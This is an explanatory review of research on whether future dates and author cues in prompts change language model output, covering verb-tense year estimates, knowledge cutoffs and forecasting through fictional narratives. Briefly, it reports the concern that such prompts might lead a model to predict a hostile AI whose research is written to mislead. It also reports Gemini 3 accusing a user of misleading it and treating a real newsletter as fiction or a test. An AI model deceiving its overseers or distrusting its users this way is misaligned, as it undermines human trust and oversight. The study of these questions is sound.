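# Effects of future dates and expert-author cues in language model prompts

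## Why would a date or an author's name change the quality of an answer?

A large language model is a program that takes the opening of a text and produces a plausible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that continue a conversation. Because the continuation depends on what came before, small details in the prompt (the text that a model receives) can change it, and people who write prompts have long tried to exploit this. Some begin a request with "You are a world-class physicist". Others put a famous author's name at the top of the page, or a date some decades in the future, hoping for the text that a better-informed author would have written. These details are *cues*, which suggest where the text comes from but add no information about the task. There is a serious argument that cues should work, and it also implies that some of them will backfire.

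### How a language model produces text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the usual formal definition of a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens before it. The model generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from this distribution and adding it to the text.

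Developers first adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting text from a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the result a *base model*. A base model is not reliably helpful, so developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. This produces an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind that most people use.

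The *system prompt* is text that the developer or some software places before the user's first message. It holds standing instructions and often today's date. The *training cutoff* is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. A model is always used some time after its cutoff, so the real date is already in the future relative to its training data.

*Conditioning* means changing a model's output by changing the text it continues, without changing its weights. The term comes from probability theory, where P(output | prompt) is the probability of an output given the prompt.

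### The conditioning argument

The case for cues runs as follows:

1. Training text varies widely in quality.
2. Details such as the date and the byline correlate with quality.
3. A program that predicts text well must use such details to infer what kind of source it is continuing.
4. So a prompt with the marks of a better source should draw out better text.

Text varies in quality, and dates and author names correlate with that quality only loosely, to a degree that depends on the cue. A physics paper from 2015 can report things that no paper from 1915 could, but a 2015 forum post about physics may be worse than either. Most of the research is about whether language models infer quality from these cues.

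Andreas tested that claim with a toy encyclopedia in which the true author of each article is known. There are three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labelling the authors. A simple linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network learned to track author type without labels because doing so lowers prediction error whenever authors differ from one another and each stays consistent.

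Xie and colleagues (2021) formalise a related idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their setting, each training document has a hidden concept that a model must infer to predict coherent next tokens. They prove when a model can also infer the concept behind a prompt made of examples, even though such prompts do not look like the training documents. A prompt with an artificial date or byline does not look much like a training document either, so the result is relevant here. But the proof covers an idealised mixture of simple statistical processes, and the encyclopedia is a toy example. For real corpora, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis that pre-training teaches models to simulate the personas in the text.

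Cues in a prompt can also lower the quality of a model's code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) found that Codex, an early model for writing programs, produced worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, than when it contained clean examples. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code narrowed it only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains this with the conditioning argument. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that faithfully predicts what comes next will also write bugs.

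Models may also write worse code after a bug because the bug makes the task harder, rather than because they are imitating a careless programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports tests in which models had to finish a program whose opening contained a potential bug. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from between 41% and 55% to between 0.5% and 3.1%. Manual inspection showed that the models commonly failed either by writing the usual completion as though the bug were absent, or by changing course and still not working around the bug. Neither looks much like imitation of a careless programmer. Chen and colleagues had considered a similar worry, that odd input might throw the model off, but judged it a minor factor because the public code in the training data is full of such mistakes. Their result is still decent evidence, though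 not proof, that context selects a level of quality, and it shows only that a bad context can lower quality.

### The 2023 proposal

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds on this argument to propose a way to get useful work out of very capable models without relying on an AI system that pursues goals of its own. The model would only predict what humans would write, and the user would choose a situation in which those humans would write something useful. The paper's running example is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

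Training data can be compared to footage from a camera. The world produces the internet, and someone scrapes and filters the internet into a training set. A prompt is one observation through this camera, and a good predictor uses it to infer what state of the world probably produced it. On this view, the date of a text is another hidden variable for the model to estimate.

A prompt set in the present can only draw out what somebody today might plausibly write, so if a model had an ability beyond that of any living author, the prompt would leave it unused. An ambitious title is not enough to change this. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what a paper with that title would contain today (a heading that named a research group's technical report drew a more direct attempt). Hubinger and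 colleagues therefore consider asking instead "what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050", referring to a website where researchers post alignment work. A predictor that took the date at face value would have to work out a plausible course of events up to 2050 and then produce what researchers would have written by then.

They also list reasons why this might fail, several of which apply to author cues as well. A prompt can show the model that a text carries the date 2050, but it can't establish that the text was written then. The model may have learned to predict only text from before a certain date, in which case it would never treat a document dated 2050 as genuine. Based partly on informal tests, they guessed that the models of the time mostly wrote what a present-day person would write when pretending to be from the future. Such text often appears in fiction and parody. A post headed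 "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke.

The most likely author may also be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine. Similarly, a cue that calls for work beyond human ability, or that places the text in a future full of AI systems, raises the chance that the model predicts an AI's output. They consider this the main danger of the whole approach, because the predicted AI might be hostile and its "research" might be written to mislead. They were agnostic about whether prompts should describe the future or an unusual version of the present, and suggested that training on dated text might make future dates work better.

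### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how one cue can help while another, which sounds more impressive, does harm. It gives the probability of a source once the cue is known:

P(source | cue) = P(cue | source) × P(source) / P(cue)

Suppose a prompt about a technical question could come from an expert paper, an ordinary post or a piece of fiction. The prior is each source's share of such prompts before any cue is considered, and the likelihood is how often text from that source includes the cue. All numbers in this example are invented.

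| Source | Prior | Likelihood of "2050, by a famous researcher" | Share after that cue | Likelihood of "technical report of a known institute" | Share after that cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert paper | 10% | 0.01 | about 15% | 0.05 | about 79% |
| Ordinary post | 80% | 0.001 | about 12% | 0.001 | about 13% |
| Fiction | 10% | 0.05 | about 74% | 0.005 | about 8% |

For the date cue, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.001 for expert papers, 0.0008 for ordinary posts and 0.005 for fiction. They add up to 0.0068, so fiction's share is about 74%. The cue raised the share of expert papers from 10% to about 15%, but it raised the share of fiction much more, because in this example fiction is five times as likely as an expert paper to carry a date of 2050 and a famous name. A cue's usefulness depends on how strongly it distinguishes the good source from the others.

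Suppose also that expert papers get the technical question right 80% of the time, ordinary posts 50% and fiction 20%. The mixture is then right 50% of the time with no cue, about 32% with the date cue and about 71% with the institute cue.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest supplying more observations when one cue leaves the source in doubt. An added detail helps only if it is more likely to appear in an expert paper than in the strongest remaining alternative. Here that alternative is fiction, where the date is more likely to appear, so adding the date weakens the institute cue. If the two cues occur independently within each kind of source, the same arithmetic gives a prompt with both about a 66% chance of coming from an expert paper and about a 33% chance of coming from fiction.

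The example describes what an ideal predictor would do; no real model stores a table of three sources. The likelihoods for a future date are especially uncertain because no training set contains genuine documents from 2050. The figure of 0.01 for expert papers represents how a model generalises beyond its data. If the model has learned a strict time limit, the right figure is zero, and the cue won't work however strongly the prior favours experts.

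### What a cue cannot add

In the invented example, a perfect cue would bring the share of expert papers to 100% and accuracy to 80%, and no cue could take accuracy higher. Real models have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if prompting, light further training or a similar technique can draw out an ability already latent in it. Marks and colleagues likewise say that a model's own capabilities limit how well its simulated characters can perform. A model may predict that a great mathematician would now give a correct proof and still be unable to write one. Similarly, dating a prompt 2050 can't supply an experimental result that nobody had obtained by the training cutoff.

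Chess allows researchers to measure both the selection and the ceiling, because ratings measure players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models only to predict the next character in plain-text records of 16 million human games. A linear readout of the larger model's internal activity could distinguish games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model had learned to estimate the players' skill, which is consistent with the conditioning argument.

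Karvonen then computed the difference between the model's average activity in strong and weak games and added it to the model's activity during games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at its lowest level. The win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2% on boards scrambled by 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% on standard boards. His explanation is that scrambled boards look like weak players' games, so the model plays weakly to match. His readout classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. On standard boards, the model was already playing close to its full ability. Subtracting the same difference easily made the model worse on both kinds of board, and cut its win rate on standard boards to 11.9%. Karvonen edited the model's internals, which is a stronger intervention than adding a line to a prompt, so his figures do not show how much effect a written cue would have.

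Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied how a model's internal state changes with its skill setting. They used Maia-2, a chess model that takes the players' ratings as an input and predicts the move that people of that rating would make. They kept the weights and the board fixed, varied the rating, and tested whether they could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal state. Average accuracy was about 96% and typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings, even though the chosen moves went from blunders to best moves. Retraining only the final layer raised best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%, so most of what strong play required was present under the novice setting too. However, they had selected positions where the rating makes this difference, and Maia-2 was trained to use a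 rating input. A general language model has no such input, and words in a prompt may or may not have a similar effect.

A cue can also help for reasons that have little to do with the source the model infers. Writing out intermediate steps lets models solve some problems they otherwise could not. If "you are an expert" leads a model to write out more steps, those steps may raise its accuracy. To separate this effect from that of the inferred source, a test has to hold the length and style of the reasoning constant.

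The argument applies most clearly to base models, but nearly all users have instruction-tuned ones. Marks and colleagues hold that the further training refines one character, the Assistant, from among those the base model could already simulate. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It reports that directions inside a model corresponding to character traits appear within the first 0.22% of one model's pre-training and can still steer the instruction-tuned version, although the study covers only four traits. If Marks and colleagues are right, cues should still have some effect after instruction tuning, but they act on a default character that developers have already pushed towards accuracy. That is closer to Karvonen's standard board than to his scrambled one. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the predictive picture is the best description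 of models trained on human feedback.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and judged quality

"Better" can mean at least three things, and a cue may move one of them without the others.

Accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. It can be measured on exam questions, arithmetic, and programs that either pass or fail their tests. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes the evaluation of code as "crisp" and less subjective than that of open-ended dialogue.

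Truthfulness is usually tested by looking for a particular kind of error, so it is narrower than accuracy in the everyday sense. TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Lin and colleagues, covers urban legends and common misunderstandings, where the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas recounts that larger models did worse on it than smaller ones under a generic prompt, as one would expect if they had become better at predicting what people say. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the truthful share from roughly 38% to 58%. That prompt also stated the wish to be truthful and included truthful examples, so the name alone does not explain the gain. A cue that steers a model away from popular myths may not help with a hard calculation, where the difficulty is not a tempting falsehood.

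Judged quality is what a person, or another model acting as judge, prefers. It is the only practical measure for essays, advice and research proposals, and researchers usually report it as a win rate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, for instance, gives a win rate of 62.8% for code reviews by a model called CriticGPT over reviews by humans. A win rate does not measure how many of the winning texts were correct. This matters for date and author cues because, under the conditioning argument, they should above all make the output resemble the work of the suggested source. A model can easily match that source's tone, structure and confidence even where it cannot match the substance. Hubinger and colleagues concede that in their own example, a prompt can elicit an article that claims to solve alignment, but the user still does not know whether it is the model's best attempt at a solution.

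## What year do models take it to be, and can a prompt change that?

For a prompt dated 2050 to work as Hubinger and colleagues proposed, the model has to treat 2050 as the present while it writes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests what year open models take as the present when nobody states one, and whether a stated year replaces it. The paper distinguishes two notions of the current year. The *associative current year* is the year at which a model's verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future. The *declarative current year* is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. In most of the tests, a date in the prompt easily changed the declarative year but hardly moved the associative one.

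### The year in a model's verbs

The test for the associative year is a short phrase, "In [year] there", which the model continues with a verb. After "In 1960 there", the likely next word is "was". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to be "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and those of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They group present and future because English often uses present forms for future events. The associative current year is then the first year y in a given range for which

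P(past | "In y there") < P(present or future | "In y there").

The five verbs took over 90% of the probability on average in every model they tested, so the measure leaves little out.

They ran the test on 13 base models with training cutoffs between September 2020 and December 2023. The associative year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It was exact for four models, one year off for seven and two years off for two. The test is not very demanding, because all the cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023, and a constant guess of 2023 would have been off by only 1.15 years on average. But the associative year also separated the two groups, since every model with a 2020 cutoff switched tense at 2020 or earlier and every model with a 2023 cutoff switched at 2021 or later.

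The associative year seems to come from simple regularities in the training text. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained OLMo 2, its open model family, in two stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, curated mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense follows the phrase "In [year] there" in samples from both stages. The counts imply a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The smaller OLMo 2 model's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 between the stages, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

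The effect also depends on the year being written in digits. When the researchers named an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models mostly chose the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, well after the cutoff. The models may have learned which verb tenses go with which numbers without connecting either to what they have learned about the world.

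### Facts older than the cutoff

A model's factual knowledge is often older than its newest training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the model best fits the version from the month with the lowest perplexity, which they call the *effective cutoff*. For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, the effective cutoff was March 2020. The RedPajama model's training data include a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted the versions from mid-2019.

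Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages whose newest releases still contain many old pages. Software meant to remove duplicates missed many copies that differed only slightly and some exact ones. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. A version of Pythia trained without the Pile's extra copies of Wikipedia had an earlier effective cutoff than the standard version.

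This method's estimated cutoffs for the 13 base models were off by 2.71 years on average, compared with 0.85 years for the associative year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who wanted to date a model's knowledge of a particular resource. For that purpose, 2019 may be the right answer for RedPajama.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found a similar lag in models' answers. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored the models against the correct answers for every year. They used F1, which measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019. Its largest version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but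 55.9 when each answer was scored against the year it matched best, which shows that it often gave an answer that had been correct at some point.

Van Adrichem and colleagues saw the same thing in OLMo 2. They asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host city of the last Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. Yet the same models switch verb tense in 2023 or 2024. So even without a date in the prompt, these models do not consistently treat one year as the present.

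### The year a model states

Base models give widely varying answers about what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is", and called the average answer, rounded to a whole year, the declarative current year. After pre-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned them an average probability of about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of instruction tuning, all ten prompts produced 2023, and the average probability rose to 60%.

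This could have happened because the model learned to follow instructions, or because it picked up a year from the fine-tuning data. To find out, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on altered data. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, so instruction tuning without any years was enough to make the answers agree. In eight other versions they shifted all the years in the data by a fixed amount. The declarative year was within one year of the intended date each time, even when that date was 2223, so the data determine which year the model settles on.

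### Separate mechanisms

The two notions also depend on different parts of the network. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by changing a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, and observing which changes affected the output.

For the associative year, they ran the larger OLMo 2 model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They then repeated the 1960 run, overwriting a single component of the activations at one layer and one token with its value from the 2040 run. If this component carries the information that determines the tense, the model should now continue the 1960 prompt with a present or future verb. An algorithm trained on about 20,000 pairs searched for such a component at each layer and token, and found one at the last token of the year, across layers 4 to 22. A randomly chosen component produced the intended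 tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which the tense didn't need to change. The search found nothing in a network with random weights, so the component reflects something the model learned.

In the early layers, this component seems to represent four-digit numbers in general. Values copied from sums such as "50 * 2 + 1066 is" changed the tense more than 90% of the time in those layers, but lost most of their effect in later layers, where the component becomes more specific to years.

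For the declarative year, the researchers used a cruder intervention. They set part of the network's output to zero at one token, over five consecutive layers, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for its original answer. When they did the same with the associative prompts, the year tokens mattered most in the early layers and the final token in the later ones. For questions about the current year, the positions that mattered depended on the wording, with no pattern common to "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time.

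This is good evidence that the two notions rely on different mechanisms in OLMo 2. It is weaker evidence that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism, because the search covered four wordings in one model, and a question about the current year contains no year for researchers to trace.

### What happens when the prompt states a year

Van Adrichem and colleagues next tried to change both years with a system prompt that read "The current year is [target year]". They tested all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned one version of the smaller OLMo 2 model with system prompts of this kind. In that version, the declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%, or six cases. (A table elsewhere in the paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%.) In a version fine-tuned without such prompts, the declarative year matched in 50.7% of cases and the associative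 year in 1.4%.

The prompt may have contributed little even to those six matches. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target, so only targets close to the model's cutoff could match. It was 2024 for a target of 2041 and 2030 for a target of 2058. With 2058 in its system prompt, the model answers "2058" when asked for the year but still writes about 2035 as the future.

The results for other models are more mixed. The table shows the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly. Model sizes are in billions of weights (B).

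| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting can't reliably shift the associative year, and the table supports that. But prompting does have an effect on at least one model. The largest Qwen 3.5 model matched more than half of the 351 targets, while a model whose associative year never moved could match at most one (0.3%). Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since the 9B model matched 1.1% and the 2B model 36.2%.

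Exact matching is also strict. An associative year that moved from 2023 to 2048 for a target of 2050 would count as a failure. The declarative score has a similar problem because it averages ten answers. If the target were 1950 and nine prompts produced 1950 but one produced 2023, the average would be 1957 and the model would fail. Some of Gemma 3's low scores may therefore come from answers that were mostly correct.

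A model given a future date in a prompt can repeat the date and still write as if it were an earlier year. The test phrase measures only the choice of tense, so it doesn't show how much this affects the quality of the work. A model could get every tense right without writing anything informative about the 2040s. The prompt was also only one sentence long, and a longer document with consistent dates was not tested.

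### Fine-tuning and weight editing

Fine-tuning moved the associative year further. In the eight models that van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned on shifted years, it was within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, and it reached 2050 for a target of 2058. But it stayed at 2020 for all three targets before 2010, and it was 2022 for a target of 2223. For some near-future dates, fine-tuning came close on both measures. For example, the model trained for 2041 stated 2041 as the current year and switched tense at 2040.

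Weight editing changes selected weights to alter a particular association. The researchers used one technique, ROME, to change the model's statement of the current year, and another, MEMIT, to change many pairings of years and tenses. ROME set the declarative year exactly in all eight cases, but the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. MEMIT brought the associative year within six years of the target in all eight cases and matched it exactly in five, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked the year. These results are consistent with the two notions being separate inside the model. Weight editing is little help to most users, who can't change the weights of the commercial models they use.

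### Asking for answers from an earlier year

Dates in prompts work better when the model only has to choose between facts it has already learned. Zhao and colleagues added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions answered as of 2022. This raised the F1 score of the largest Llama 2 model on the 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.4. The date alone doesn't account for the gain, because they chose the five examples for their good results on a separate set of questions. Fine-tuning on 2022 answers, without mentioning the year, raised the score to 27.9.

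On the same test, the score for matching the correct answer from any year fell slightly, from 55.9 to 54.1. The prompt made Llama 2 choose newer answers but did not make it more likely to give an answer that had ever been correct. The conditioning argument predicts this when the training data contain answers from several years. For a date after the cutoff, the model has no learned answers to choose from.

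Researchers also want to move the date backwards, because they can't fairly test how well a model would have predicted the events of 2015 if its training data describe them. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can make a model answer as though its training had ended earlier, which they call a *prompted knowledge cutoff*. They wrote two prompts telling the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must ignore anything later, however obvious it seems. They tried both on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

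The questions come in three sets. The first has 675 questions, with a cutoff in 2022, about facts that changed, such as who the US president is. The second has 303 words that were new or had changed meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third has 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. A model whose knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it could not know that a pandemic would delay them until 2021.

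With the cutoff prompt, the model changed its answers for about 82.5% of the changed facts, but only 19.2% of the questions about unmentioned events. For 70.0% of the words, its definition moved closer to the older meaning, which is a lenient criterion because even a small move counts. Some of the counterfactual answers are also debatable. For example, "gradual growth" is the expected answer to a question about predicting Nvidia's 2023 share price from the standpoint of 2021.

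Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the questions about unmentioned events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the task requires working out causes and consequences as well as recalling facts.

A follow-up shows how much these figures depend on the choice of questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used one of the same prompts but kept only the counterfactual and factual questions that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o's success rate on the counterfactual questions was 57%, compared with 14% in the original study. One likely reason is that a model that gives the older answer even without a cutoff has nothing to change, and the original scoring counts that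 as a failure. The filter would remove such cases. But this can't explain why GPT-4o's success on changed facts fell from 86% to 65%, so I would not put much weight on any single percentage.

Asai and colleagues also got the model to keep to its cutoff more often by asking it to restate the cutoff in one short sentence, then recall a relevant fact and its year, before answering. This raised GPT-4o's success on counterfactual questions from 51% to 66% on a stricter measure, which requires the correct answer and not just a changed one. Asking it to think step by step lowered the figure to 25%. They attribute the drop to written reasoning bringing up events from after the cutoff. This doesn't fit easily with the success of DeepSeek-R1 and o3, although a model trained to reason may respond differently from one that is only told to.

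They then asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs set zero to nine years before the event. The plain cutoff prompt got the correct answer, "No", in 72% of cases on average, and adding both recall steps raised this to 90%. The plain prompt therefore failed more than a quarter of the time, even though the question named the event the model should ignore.

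The questions about unmentioned events are the most similar to prompting with a future date, because in both cases the model has to work out consequences that are not stated in the prompt. If anything, moving the date backwards should be easier than moving it forwards, since the training data contain plenty of text from the earlier period.

### Models that reject the true date

Models sometimes reject a correct date. The best-known case comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and suggested he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and that it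 had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as saying it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a case similar to Karpathy's, from a September 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison about Google's Nano Banana model. When asked about the main events of December 2024, the model replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. The error looks more like the gap between a model's official cutoff and what it treats as the present, since a lack of later training data can't explain it.

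*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a milder form of the same problem, which appeared when a writer used Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The summary of the model's reasoning that Google shows users described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", though the model edited the text anyway. This resembles the worked example in the previous section, where a date beyond the training data made fiction the most likely source. The post's title suggests a different cause, that the model is too ready to treat prompts as tests. Both explanations could be true, and one person's account isn't enough to separate them.

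These anecdotes show that models can reject or discount a true date, but not how often they do. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested part of this in newer models. The Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion or more weights gave the stated year for all 351 targets, including dates more than two centuries away, and showed no sign of disputing it. But a model can repeat a date without accepting it, as Gemini 3 did when it went along with 2025 while its reasoning summary called the year fictional. To find out whether a model has accepted a date, a user would have to look at its reasoning or the rest of its output.

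## Does a later date draw out better work or true predictions?

A model can respond to a future-dated prompt in at least three ways. Given the opening of an economic report dated March 2035, it might try to predict what an economist would report then. It might write what someone today would write under a false date, using current statistics and worries. Or it might write fiction, in which the figures only have to suit the story.

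Hubinger and colleagues considered dating a prompt 2050. Such a prompt could draw out later insights only if the model predicted the future, and a reader often can't tell from the output whether it did. For example, a novelist inventing an election result may pick the favourite, and so may a careful forecaster. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that the model treated the date as real.

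### Informal tests on GPT-3.5

In informal tests, Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present rather than the date in the prompt, even when they told it to write a genuine future text. This may be because models choose verb tenses as if the current year were near their training cutoff, whatever date the prompt states. Van Adrichem and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests on open models.

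They also asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing obvious in the text tied it to a particular year. This suggests the model treated future text as fake, but its answers followed no consistent rule. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted articles whose dates were much more obviously wrong, such as a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to odd-numbered years, when the United States holds no midterms, and a report of snowy weather in New York dated July.

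A model that overlooks snow in July is probably not working out when a text could have been written. It may reject texts dated after 2022 because of a cruder association with the digits of the date. Hubinger and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and indirect, and gave no error rates. They concluded only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, and noted that direct evidence would be hard to get without good tools for reading a model's internal state.

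They also withdrew their one example about the quality of the work after further tests convinced them that "the effect wasn't clearly real". According to a footnote, an earlier draft used a future date to get a more direct attempt at solving alignment from GPT-3.5, where the published paper uses a research group's name. Each example in the paper was their first attempt rather than the best of many, but one output isn't enough to separate the effect of a date from the effect of any small change in wording.

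A controlled test would give a model the same research task many times and change only the date, including past dates for comparison. Judges would score the answers without knowing which date each prompt used. The studies below instead test whether a future setting makes predictions more accurate, which is easier to score because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened.

### Stories about the 2022 Academy Awards

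In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) reported a much larger test, run between April and June 2023. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 about events of 2022 because the models' training data then ended in September 2021.

For each award they wrote two prompts. The direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win, given the buzz around them and the patterns of previous years. The other prompt was a *future narrative*, a request for a story in which characters witness or look back on events after the model's training cutoff. In this story, a family watches the 2022 ceremony, the presenter reads out the same nominees, and the scene ends with the winner's name. Two research assistants with separate accounts each ran every prompt 50 times on each model, for a total of 100 trials per prompt per model.

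The table shows the share of trials that named the actual winner.

| Award and winner | ChatGPT-3.5, direct | ChatGPT-3.5, story | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
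| Best Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

(For ChatGPT-4 on Best Picture, the paper gives 3% and 17% in another passage.)

For every award, ChatGPT-4 named the winner more often in a story than when asked directly. With ChatGPT-3.5, the story prompt sometimes only made the mistakes more consistent. That model wrongly gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons in 83% of its stories. For Best Actress, it mostly named Kristen Stewart when asked directly (68%) and Olivia Colman in stories (69%), and both were wrong. ChatGPT-4 also missed Best Picture in most trials. Pham and Cunningham suggest this may be because Best Picture has ten nominees, while the acting awards have five.

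They had picked the Academy Awards partly because they expected them to be easy to predict. Journalists had written a great deal about the films and actors before the cutoff, and people already saw Smith as a strong contender in 2021. But the award ceremonies that usually foreshadow the results all took place in 2022, so the models should not have known about them.

### Stories about inflation and unemployment

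The economic questions were harder because the answer is a number for each month rather than a name from a list. Pham and Cunningham asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment from September 2021 to the middle of 2022. Neither model gave any figure in 100 direct trials.

They then tried three stories:

- An unnamed economist recites the monthly figures to undergraduates during a lecture on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment.
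- Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve at the time, gives the figures in a speech in October 2022.
- Powell gives the same speech, but the prompt first mentions Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the embargo on Russian oil and gas.

The researchers compared the inflation answers with the actual rate and with a University of Michigan survey of the inflation that consumers expected.

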